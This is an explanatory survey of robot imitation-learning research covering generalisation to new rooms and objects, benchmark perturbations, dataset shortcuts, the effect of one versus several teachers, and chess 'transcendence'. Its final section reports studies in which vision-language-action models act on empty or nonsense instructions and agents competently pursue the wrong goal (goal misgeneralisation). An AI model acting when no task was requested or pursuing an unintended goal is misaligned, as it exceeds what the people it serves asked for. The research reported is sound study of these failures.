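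Zhang and colleagues' system pretrains a network on human videos, then uses robot demonstrations to teach it to recognise conditions from a predefined list. As the robot works, the network selects the conditions that matter at that moment, and a program writes them into the text that a world-action model receives along with its camera images. Zhang and colleagues report more successes with this system than with the same world-action models alone. But people wrote the list and the rules connecting the conditions, so the system can select only from causes that its designers had already thought of.

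## How far does a learned task carry over to new objects, scenes and instructions?

In the same amount of time, a teacher can demonstrate a task hundreds of times in one kitchen or a few dozen times in each of several kitchens. Lin and colleagues (2024) measured which works better in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They used handheld grippers to record people pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained diffusion policies on different portions of the recordings and tested them only with objects or in rooms that weren't in the training data. The study took over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots.

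### Why more repetitions soon stop helping

Evaluators awarded up to three points for each step of a task, and the score was the total divided by the maximum, so a perfect policy scores 1. When all the training took place in one room, demonstrations with 8 different objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects, and 32 brought it above 0.9. New rooms were harder to handle than new objects. When the training data covered only a few rooms, adding a room raised the score less than adding an object did.

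The team then recorded in 32 rooms with a different object in each. Let $N$ be the number of room-and-object pairs in the training data and $S$ the score in new rooms with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law,

$$1-S \approx \beta N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants fitted to the results. Under such a law, each doubling of $N$ removes the same share of the remaining shortfall. The mouse policy scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, and Lin and colleagues predict that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. Together, these figures imply that each doubling removes roughly 30% of the shortfall. The prediction extends a line through six data points a long way past the last one, though, and the team didn't test it.

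More demonstrations in the same rooms helped only up to about 50 per pair. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, the scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations. The previous section suggests why. The first few dozen demonstrations in a kitchen show the bottle in different places, so they rule out policies that always reach for the same spot. Further demonstrations still show the same worktop under the same lamp, so they can't rule out policies that depend on either.

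With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials at pouring water in new rooms with new bottles, and in 92.5% at placing the mouse. The team then used the same method for folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for these two tasks in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials with towels and 90% with the charger. Each figure comes from about 40 trials, so the true rates could easily be ten points lower.

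The varied demonstrations weren't enough by themselves. The policies started with a vision network that other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of images. When Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch, the pouring score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03.

Each of these policies performed a single task and received no instructions, and the new objects were always of a familiar kind. The results therefore show that a robot can learn to pour from almost any bottle in almost any room, but they do not show that it can use an instruction to decide whether to pour.

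### Altering a benchmark that models had nearly solved

Many developers use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket, to test robots that follow instructions. By 2025, several vision-language-action models scored above 95%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from differences in the starting positions that are too small to see. A model can therefore score well by replaying what it memorised.

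Researchers altered the tasks in a simulated benchmark on which three models, OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, had all scored above 90%. When they moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 on one group of tasks fell to zero, and that of π0.5 fell to 38%. In a separate test that shifted an object by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. The gripper typically went to where the object had been in training. Even when the researchers removed the salad dressing it was meant to pick up, the gripper went to the old location and closed on empty air.

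*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of two of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
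| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Position of the room camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |

The team calls these changes modest, but that's debatable for the camera, which could move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene. A lab could avoid this by bolting the camera down, but making sure the arm always starts in the same pose would be harder.

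A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the room camera was in a new position. Three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks when Fei and colleagues blacked out the room camera's image.

Clutter barely reduced the performance of about half the models, including π0. Moving the target object reduced performance much more, as one would expect if a policy had learned where an object such as the salad dressing is placed instead of what it looks like.

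Real kitchens change in several ways at once. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{AB}$ the rate with both. If each change multiplied the chance of success by its own factor, regardless of the other, then

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}.$$

In a test of such pairs, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time with a moved camera and 39.1% with a new starting pose. Taking 97.1% for $s_0$, the formula predicts 23% for the two together, but the measured rate was 19%. Twelve of the 15 pairs tested showed a statistically significant interaction, so testing one change at a time makes a policy look somewhat more robust than it is.

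### Does the robot use the instruction?

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success rates by about 25 percentage points on average, less than any other change except new background textures. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank to test whether the models interpreted the new wording correctly or made no use of it. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's group of tasks with different target objects. Its success rate fell substantially only on long tasks.

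Then they kept the scene the same and named a different target. A robot that had learned to put the alphabet soup in the basket now had to put the butter there. Success dropped nearly to zero, and in most of the recordings they examined, the robot still picked up the soup. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot carried out the task it had learned for that scene.

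High scores on reworded instructions are hard to interpret. A policy that ignores language altogether does the same thing whatever the instruction is, so rewording won't lower its score. A test has to change the meaning of the instruction as well as the wording to distinguish such a policy from one that understands.

Even so, these models don't seem to ignore language completely. In the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of tasks with reworded instructions in the group where tasks differ by object, but only 53.2% in a group where they differ by goal. Rewording the instructions couldn't have lowered its success rate that much if the words had no effect on its movements.

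A robot that has learned two tasks may not be able to follow an instruction to combine them. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks. When asked to do one and then the other, it consistently failed and replayed fragments of movements from its training. This is a single example, but it's a fair test of whether the model had learned two reusable skills, because a person who can do both steps needs no demonstration of the sequence.

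### Have newer models fixed this?

Developers have closed much of the gap on LIBERO-Plus in 2026. The world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) averaged 87.8% success on the altered tasks, compared with 98.2% on the original ones. With a new starting pose it succeeded 96.2% of the time, while π0 had managed only 6% on the same part of the benchmark. Other new models' success rates fall further on the altered tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 dropped from 96.75% to 80.03%.

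Moved cameras are still a problem for models trained only on the original demonstrations. The world-action model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) averaged 86.7% over all seven kinds of change but only 58.1% with new camera positions. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 41.5% for its own model on that kind of change.

Scores on LIBERO-PRO have improved far less:

| Change in LIBERO-PRO | Success of the policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) |
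|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 93.0% |
| Objects look different | 71.9% |
| Objects moved | 18.1% |
| Different task | 21.5% |

The average is 51.1%, and the same paper gives 53.4% for π0.5. But *ΔWAM* reports a score of about 86% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, probably because most of the changes in that benchmark don't alter the correct movement. The robot has to recognise a familiar situation under different lighting or from another angle. When objects are moved or the task is changed in LIBERO-PRO, the robot has to move differently.

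The policy's 93% on reworded instructions also looks less impressive beside its 21.5% on different tasks, even though LIBERO-PRO builds those tasks from objects and actions that appear in training. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that when another new model fails on these tasks, the robot typically goes back to the task it was trained on. Older models did the same with the alphabet soup.

All of these benchmark results come from simulation. On a real robot, HOST lost at most 9 percentage points when conditions changed, so losses in simulation may not predict losses on real robots. HOST also follows a new video for each task, which none of the models above do.

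### How a dataset creates shortcuts

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, attribute such failures to the way researchers assemble large datasets. Many general-purpose policies have trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines smaller collections into a dataset of over a million recordings. Each lab recorded its own few tasks with its own robot, table and camera angle. A policy can therefore often recognise the lab from the background and use that to predict which task is likely.

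In one simulated test, the team gave three policies trained on the collection the instruction to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller collections. All three picked up a can of cola instead, a task that appears only in another of the smaller collections. The team thinks the policies relied more on visual cues than on the instruction.

The mutual information $I(u,v)$ measures the strength of such a clue, where $u$ is what the task depends on, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ is something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Suppose two labs contribute equal numbers of recordings and have no objects or angles in common, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each lab. The camera angle then identifies the lab but gives no further information about $u$. Since the two labs are equally likely, $I(u,v)=1$ bit.

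To see how much of the total this is, write $H$ for entropy, the number of bits needed on average to specify a value. Specifying $u$ takes one bit for the lab plus the average entropy within the labs, and the same goes for $v$. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the labs, then $H(u)+H(v) = 2 + C/2$, and the normalised information is

$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{2}{2+C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

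With one object and one camera angle per lab, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle fully identifies the task. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each lab, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8, and the result falls to a third, even though the angle still identifies the lab. Only overlap between the labs can prevent this, and if both use all the same objects and angles equally often, the information is zero.

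Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, using one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second. When they swapped the cameras, the robot usually did the task it had learned from that camera position, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. They then added demonstrations of a third task filmed from both positions, so camera position no longer determined the task in the training data. The robot stopped relying on camera position to choose the task, and success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, although the new demonstrations didn't contain those combinations.

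More variety can also make a shortcut worse. In a simulated experiment, the team increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations fell to zero because each position now identified a single task.

This seems to conflict with the scaling study, in which each room had its own object and the policies still worked in new rooms. The results probably differ because each of Lin and colleagues' policies learned only one task. The room could indicate which bottle was present but not where it was on the table, and the policy had to pour in every room.

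### Can variety be manufactured?

Filming in 32 kitchens is a lot of work, so researchers also try to generate varied recordings. Xing and colleagues used an image generator to redraw each recording from the other camera's position. This raised success on the swapped combinations from 20% to 55%, less than the 75% they got with real demonstrations of a third task.

Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's original movements in altered simulations and kept more than 20,000 successful runs. After fine-tuning on these, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, mostly on the kinds of change the programmers had included in the new recordings. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The recordings contained many camera positions but no new starting poses, because replaying a movement from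 a different pose wouldn't work.

That also makes the higher score less informative. The camera positions in the new recordings differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The same caution applies to *ZimaBlue*, where training on LIBERO-Plus recordings raised success with moved cameras from 58.1% to 95.4%. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that such training raised a model's overall score from 80.2% to 91.8%, but warns that the second figure no longer measures robustness to unfamiliar changes.

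Altered images still show the robot doing the task in one way. In *KnowDemo*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to generate different ways of doing it from a single human video. For example, if a person puts a banana in a drawer and closes the drawer by its handle, the banana has to end up inside and the drawer has to be shut, but pushing the front panel would work just as well.

The system works in stages:

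1. A vision-language model watches the video and lists the steps, the conditions each step must meet, and the choices that could have been different.
2. Software builds a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, including the drawer's geometry and the way it slides.
3. For each permitted variation, a program proposes grasps and movements that fit the copy.
4. A planner looks for a complete path without collisions, and the simulator carries it out.
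5. The system keeps the attempt as a demonstration if every condition holds at the end.

In the third stage, the task limits the direction from which the gripper may approach. If $d$ is the preferred direction and $g$ the proposed approach, both as arrows of length 1, the program accepts only grasps with

$$g^{\top}d \ge \cos\alpha,$$

which means that the two directions differ by no more than the angle $\alpha$. A cup that has to go into a drawer needs a grasp from above, so that the gripper can get out again. A cup underneath an open drawer needs one from the side. Choosing the approach this way raised the share of proposals with a workable plan from 29 of 50 to 50 of 50 for the first cup, and from 23 of 50 to 45 of 50 for the second.

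The gain in variety was smaller. The system found two ways to do the drawer task and two orders for placing a banana and an orange on a plate, whereas copying the video would have produced only one of each. It found only one way to close a microwave, pushing the door, though it pushed at different points.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 or 200 of the simulated demonstrations per task and ran it on a real arm. The robot put the banana in the drawer and closed the drawer in 10 of 20 trials, closed the microwave in 14 and placed both fruits in 11. The fruit policy sometimes started with the banana and sometimes with the orange, so the variety in the demonstrations carried over into its behaviour. But the team didn't train a comparison policy on demonstrations that all used one method, so it's unclear whether the variety made the robot more successful. The robot failed when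 something hid the target, or when the furniture stood far from its position in the generated demonstrations.

The system also relies on the vision-language model to identify what matters. If the person used the handle because the paint on the front panel was wet, the model might still list pushing the panel as an acceptable alternative. Pushing would close the drawer in the simulator, so the mistake would go into the training data.

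### What each kind of change costs

The 2025 figures marked "average" below are averages over Fei and colleagues' ten models. Losses are in percentage points.

| Change | Evidence | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| New room and new object of a familiar kind | Lin and colleagues: four tasks on real robots, 32 training rooms | At most 8 to 15, since 85% to 92.5% of trials succeeded |
| Background textures | Fei and colleagues; *ΔWAM* | 23 on average in 2025; 4 for *ΔWAM* |
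| Lighting | Fei and colleagues | 30 on average in 2025 |
| Camera position | Fei and colleagues; *ZimaBlue* | 62 on average in 2025; *ZimaBlue* still fails in 42% of trials without special training |
| Robot's starting pose | Fei and colleagues; *ΔWAM* | 60 on average in 2025; 2 for *ΔWAM* |
| Objects moved | Zhou and colleagues; *HABILIS Brain 0* | From over 90% to between 0% and 38% on one group of tasks in 2025; 18% success in 2026 |
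| Same request in other words | Fei and colleagues; *ΔWAM* | 25 on average in 2025; 7 for *ΔWAM*; a policy that ignores words would lose nothing |
| Different request | Fei and colleagues; *HABILIS Brain 0* | Nearly everything in 2025; 21% success in 2026 |
| Two learned steps in one request | Zhou and colleagues: one example | Consistent failure |

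## Does it matter whether there is one teacher or many?

A team with time for 200 demonstrations can have one person record them all, or ask four people to record 50 each. Few experiments isolate the effect of this choice. Adding teachers usually also adds recordings, skill levels and rooms, and Lin and colleagues' results show that new rooms help on their own. A fair test keeps the number of demonstrations and the scenes fixed and changes only the people.

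### When two good paths make a bad one

The main argument for a single teacher is consistency, because a policy trained on squared distance averages demonstrations that differ. Take the milk jug again, and suppose the gripper has to stay at least 7 cm from its centre to miss it. One teacher always passes 10 cm to the right, and another always passes 10 cm to the left. If a share $q$ of the demonstrations goes right, the policy picks the sideways position $c$ that minimises

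$$q\,(c-10)^2 + (1-q)\,(c+10)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $c = 10(2q-1)$. With only the first teacher, $q$ is 1 and the gripper passes safely at 10 cm. With equal numbers from both, $c$ is 0 and the gripper hits the jug in the middle. Even if 80% of the demonstrations go right, $c$ is 6 cm and the gripper still hits it.

Some policies avoid the average by representing several options at once. One kind outputs a handful of bell curves with weights $w_i$,

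$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(a;\,\mu_i,\sigma_i^2),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of a curve and $\sigma_i$ its width. With one curve around −10 cm and another around +10 cm, the path through the jug has almost no probability. The robot picks a curve according to the weights and then a movement from that curve.

Diffusion policies can also represent both options, but in practice they often settle on one. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a test in which a robot could turn a T-shaped block to its target by pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise. Every batch of training data contained both directions equally, but each of ten trained policies almost always turned the block in one direction. That direction varied between training runs, so the task itself wasn't causing the preference.

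Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found something similar with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies. Where going left or right around the block was equally good, all the sampled movements went to one side. When the robot carried out the average of 64 sampled movements, success fell only from 97% to 95%. It should have fallen much further if half the movements had gone left and half right.

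They then compared flow policies with policies trained on squared distance, using the same networks for both. Over 28 benchmarks the two mostly did equally well, and the flow policies were clearly better only on a few high-precision tasks. This suggests that the jug example exaggerates the danger, at least for the demonstrations in common benchmarks. The conflict may also be brief. Once the gripper is a few centimetres to the left of the jug, every demonstration that passed through that spot continues left. *MARS Policy* (2026) builds on this by adding randomness only when a policy has a real choice.

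A single teacher can also give conflicting demonstrations. Suppose the teacher goes left around the jug whenever somebody is sitting on the right, but the robot's camera shows only the tabletop. The teacher is following a sensible rule, but the choice looks random in the recordings. For this reason, *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) judges demonstrations by how consistent they are given what the policy can observe.

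### One skilled operator or six of mixed skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes an early comparison of one teacher with several. An experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by steering a simulated robot. Another 300 came from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators, who recorded 50 each. The team trained policies with and without a memory of recent observations.

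| Task | Policy with memory: one operator, then six | Policy without memory: one operator, then six |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a can to another bin | 100%, 100% | 95%, 86% |
| Placing a square nut on a rod | 84%, 78% | 79%, 53% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 71%, 65% | 17%, 11% |

Policies trained on the single operator's data did at least as well in every comparison, despite having 100 fewer demonstrations. For the policies with memory, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, but the drop from 79% to 53% is too large to be explained by that variation.

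The comparison can't show that six teachers are worse than one, because four of the six were also less skilled. Mandlekar and colleagues partly separated the effect of skill from that of the number of teachers by training on subsets of the six. With 100 demonstrations of the nut task from the two experienced operators, the policy with memory succeeded 66% of the time and the policy without memory 59%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two inexperienced operators raised the first figure to 73% but lowered the second to 47%. Perhaps a policy that has seen the last few movements can identify which operator's style it is following and continue in that style.

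Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, reused these recordings, keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. They trained some policies on 40 demonstrations of the nut task from one experienced operator, and others on 20 from each of the two experienced operators. The single-operator policies had higher log-odds of success ($\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a success rate $p$), by 0.60 on average. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, that would mean a rise to 31%, with a margin of error from 23% to 40%. Policies trained on the two inexperienced operators' demonstrations showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance.

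Mixing skill levels had a cost of its own. Within a time limit of 25 seconds, it took 155 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to match 100 from the experienced pair. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a half-and-half set would need to be larger than the experienced set by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.55} \approx 1.22,$$

or 122 demonstrations. It actually needed 13% more than that, about 138.

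The inexperienced operators were at a disadvantage on this task mostly because they were slow. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on their data succeeded 52% of the time, close to the 57% for policies trained on data from the two experienced operators. Policies trained on half of each group's data succeeded 47% of the time, slightly less often than those trained on the inexperienced operators' data alone.

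The number of demonstrations needed also varied between pairs of operators. One pair of an experienced and an inexperienced operator needed about 30% more than predicted, while another such pair needed about 15% fewer. Most of this difference seems to come from the individuals, because one inexperienced operator's recordings were much less useful than the other's. Matching the average experienced operator took about 2.5 times as many demonstrations from the weaker of the two and 1.4 times as many from the other. Once Guo and colleagues accounted for how well each operator's recordings worked alone, they found little sign that the particular pairing mattered.

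A second person's recordings can still be useful. Adding 40 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to 40 from the experienced pair helped as much as adding about 18 more from the experienced pair. Guo and colleagues tested only four operators on two simulated tasks, so other people could well produce different figures.

### The same path at different speeds

Teachers who follow the same path can still give conflicting demonstrations if they move at different speeds. Many policies output actions for a fixed number of time steps at once. If a fast teacher gets from the table to the cup in that time and a slow one gets halfway, the training data pairs the same camera image with two different sequences of actions.

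Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that developers should keep differences in path, which can be useful alternatives, and remove differences in speed. They train a small network to predict the typical amount of movement $\hat v(o_t)$ from the camera images at time $t$. For each training example, a program then looks for the number of recorded steps $L$ that contains this much movement:

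$$L = \arg\min_{L}\,\bigl|\hat v(o_t) - v(a_{t:t+L})\bigr|.$$

Here $v$ measures the movement in a stretch of the recording. Suppose the policy outputs 30 steps and the hand typically travels 12 cm in that time. The fast teacher covers 12 cm in 20 steps and the slow one in 40. The program stretches the fast recording and compresses the slow one so that both cover 12 cm in 30 steps. A single speed for the whole task wouldn't work, because a robot should slow down to insert a plug.

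Applying this correction in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score on four real-robot tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. Using 2.5 times as much pretraining data gave about the same overall gain. In another test, 60 corrected demonstrations were more useful than 120 uncorrected ones.

Shi and colleagues describe this as a problem of diversity among experts, but they didn't vary the number of experts. A single teacher also speeds up with practice and slows down when tired, and the correction would remove those differences too. The correction wouldn't suit table tennis, where speed is part of the task.

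Keeping all the differences in path may also be a mistake. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a planning program to generate demonstrations of stacking cubes and inserting a peg. They made the arm pass through a point on a circle above its target, and a larger circle produced more varied approaches. As variety increased, a diffusion policy's success first rose and then fell. Some variety shows the policy more of the space around the path, but too much makes it ambiguous which approach to take.

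The best amount of variety was smaller for policies already good at the task. For the pretrained π0.5, more variety mostly lowered success. Since a program produced these paths, differences in human skill or speed can't explain the effect. This suggests that a team fine-tuning a capable model on a few dozen demonstrations should ask its teachers to agree on a method first.

### Habits that look like part of the task

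The main argument for several teachers is that, with only one, the teacher's habits are indistinguishable from the task. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) gives an example in which several people used a portable system to steer two robot arms through a task with an egg. The arms have to meet during the task, and each person brought them together in a different zone, although the surroundings were the same. Recordings from one of these people would give a policy no evidence that the arms could meet anywhere else. A rule such as "meet 10 cm left of centre" would not fit recordings from several people.

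New surroundings can also change a teacher's habits. When the same person did the egg task in different places, the meeting point moved, largely because the height and position of the equipment changed the person's posture. Adding rooms to a study may therefore bring some of the benefit of adding teachers.

In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of teachers matters when the amount of video stays the same. They trained models on two hours of video of people folding clothes in one scene, divided among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people. Then they measured how accurately each model predicted the hand movements of someone who wasn't in the training data. Models trained on more people predicted more accurately. The same was true with eight hours of video from eight scenes and between 4 and 12 people, but each additional person made less difference as the team added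 scenes.

This is a cleaner test than most, but its result is about predicting how people act. A robot that folds clothes needs only one method that works and doesn't have to predict how a stranger would fold them. Punamiya and colleagues ran no robot trials for this part of their study and say that such trials are still needed. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the advantage of single operators in Guo and colleagues' simulations, where success meant that the nut ended up on the rod.

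These two studies from 2026 come closest to varying only the teachers. One has only four operators and the other has no robot, so the question remains largely open for real robots.

### How a student can beat all its teachers

With enough teachers, a model can sometimes outperform every one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this by training networks to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. A network trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500.

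The reason is that weak players often make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each choose correctly in 80% of situations, always make the same choice in the same situation, and go wrong independently of one another. If there are only two choices and the student follows the majority, it is right whenever at least two teachers are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

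When the student learns from several teachers, it is right 89.6% of the time, more often than any of them. It is right only 80% of the time when it learns from one, because there are no other teachers to outweigh that one's mistakes.

Shared mistakes reduce or remove the gain. If all three teachers go wrong in the same 20% of situations, the student is again right 80% of the time. If they share half of their mistakes and make the rest independently, the student is right about 87% of the time. The teachers also have to be right more than half the time. If three teachers make independent mistakes and are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

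If a single teacher's mistakes are random slips, though, a student can learn to avoid them. When the teacher makes the correct choice on 80% of visits to every situation, that choice is the most common one in each, so a student that always makes the most common choice would be right every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this too. A second teacher is therefore needed to correct habits, but more demonstrations from the first can be enough to correct slips.

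In either case the student mustn't copy its teachers too faithfully. If it makes each choice as often as they do, its expected score is the average of theirs,

$$R(\text{student}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{teacher}_i),$$

for $k$ teachers who contribute equally, and an average can't exceed the best of them. The chess networks therefore played at a low *temperature*, a setting that favours likely moves. In its usual form, a temperature $\tau$ changes the probability $p_i$ of each move to

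$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

If a network gives a good move a 50% probability and two blunders 25% each, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises the good move's probability to 89%. At a temperature close to zero, the network nearly always plays the most likely move, which works like a majority vote.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning from a position by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that a weak player plays sensibly for most of a game and then blunders.

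A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. The researchers found less variety in those players' moves and suggest that stronger players have more mistakes in common. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who slips more often, but carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player.

The teachers can know different things. If three teachers each understand a different third of the situations and otherwise pick at random from ten actions, the correct action in any situation makes up $\frac13 + \frac23\times\frac1{10} = 40\%$ of their choices, and each wrong action less than 7%. A student that takes the most common action is therefore right in every situation, although each teacher is right only 40% of the time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass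 its sources (skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation) and studies them using simulated experts who know different facts.

### Can robots benefit from a vote?

Two people never reach for a cup in exactly the same way, so a robot policy has to combine similar movements rather than count votes for identical ones, as it could with chess moves. Averaging works well when the teachers' errors are small and independent. If three teachers aim for the same point and each typically misses by 6 mm in a random direction along one axis, the average of their positions typically misses by $6/\sqrt3 \approx 3.5$ mm. But if they pass a jug on different sides, averaging their paths gives a movement that none of them would have made.

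Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues ran a rough counterpart of the temperature experiment. They replaced the random starting numbers of their flow policies with zeros, so that the robot always did the same thing in the same situation. The success rate stayed the same on two tasks and fell from 80% to 78% on a third. Removing the randomness had made the chess networks stronger, but it brought no improvement here. However, these policies already produced mostly one option in a given situation, so there may have been little variation to remove.

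Robot teachers may also share more of their mistakes than weak chess players do. Both inexperienced operators in Guo and colleagues' study were slow, and pooling their recordings didn't cancel the slowness. Policies trained on the inexperienced pair took 1.95 times as long to get from grasping the nut to placing it as policies trained on the experienced pair, compared with a ratio of 1.74 in the demonstrations. A third slow operator wouldn't have helped, but practice with a reward for speed, as in RECAP, might.

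## When does learned behaviour extend beyond the intended task?

Policies trained on slow operators' recordings were slow themselves, although nobody had tried to teach slowness. A learner can pick up more than pace from its lessons, and it can apply them where nobody wants them. Researchers have found four kinds of overreach:

| What the learner does | Example with the cup | Where researchers have found it |
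|---|---|---|
| Copies an incidental habit | The teacher taps the cup on the table before lifting it, and so does the robot | Robots, simulated agents and language models |
| Acts when nobody wants the task done | Someone types "xxx" and the robot hangs up the cup | Robots |
| Competently pursues the wrong goal | The robot copies a confused visitor and hangs the cup on the wrong hook | Mostly simulated agents |
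| Picks up a trait unrelated to the task | Lessons about cups change the medical advice the robot gives | Language models |

### Copying incidental habits

Every demonstration contains details that don't matter to the task, and a policy may copy them. Pan, Yu and colleagues' policy, for example, carried each object to where it had started in the video before doing anything else.

Habits are easier to study in text than in movement, because an experimenter can decide exactly what the examples have in common. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums such as $x + y - 3$. In each, a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then gives the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but it still asked a question when there were no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's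 6?" and answered 8 only after the person replied.

The ten examples fit both "ask about each unknown" and "ask at least once, then answer". The text above them described a computer that gives the value once it knows all the variables, which supports the first rule, but Gopher followed the second. Shah and colleagues count this as a wrong goal. It could equally be a habit, because Gopher still got the sum right and the only fault was a pointless question.

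Children copy needless steps too. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* reports that they do so more when a task is difficult, and that they prefer to copy an adult when the task is new to them. A robot trained on one person's recordings cannot choose whom to copy.

### Acting when nobody wants the task done

If every recording shows someone carrying out a task, a cloned policy is trained on no examples in which the right response is to do nothing.

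In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language-action models empty, neutral or nonsense instructions. They counted an attempt as a "non-start" if the arm touched nothing, completed nothing and stayed within 5 cm of its starting position. π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7 had no non-starts in 200 attempts with each kind of instruction, which puts the true non-start rate below about 2%. One version of GR00T completed a task in more than 60% of these attempts.

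A model can often infer which task to do from the scene alone. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), the gripper mostly closed around the object from the training task when there was no instruction. When the instruction named a different object, the grasps were spread around both objects.

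Jang and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the arm still when an instruction specified no task. Adding a prefix to the instruction didn't work in any model, because the models processed it as part of a task description. A separate gate, which holds the arm in place unless the instruction specifies a task, worked in five of the six models. In the sixth, the gate let through 34% of attempts with the instruction "xxx", and the robot completed a task in most of those. Fine-tuning on examples of inaction stopped GR00T from completing tasks under such instructions, but didn't always make the arm hold still. In one training run, the arm became motionless under "do something" from only two more starting situations than before.

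An instruction can also make sense but be impossible to carry out. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, their robot closed its gripper on empty air because it had not first checked that the object was there. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to instructions that contradict themselves, describe an object's position wrongly or ask for something physically impossible. Each is paired with an instruction that the robot can carry out in the same scene, so a robot that never moved would fail half the test.

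*VLN-NF* (2026) sends navigation agents to look for objects that aren't where the instruction says they are. The agent has to explore before it reports "not found", because one look through the door isn't enough for a mobile robot to establish that an object is missing.

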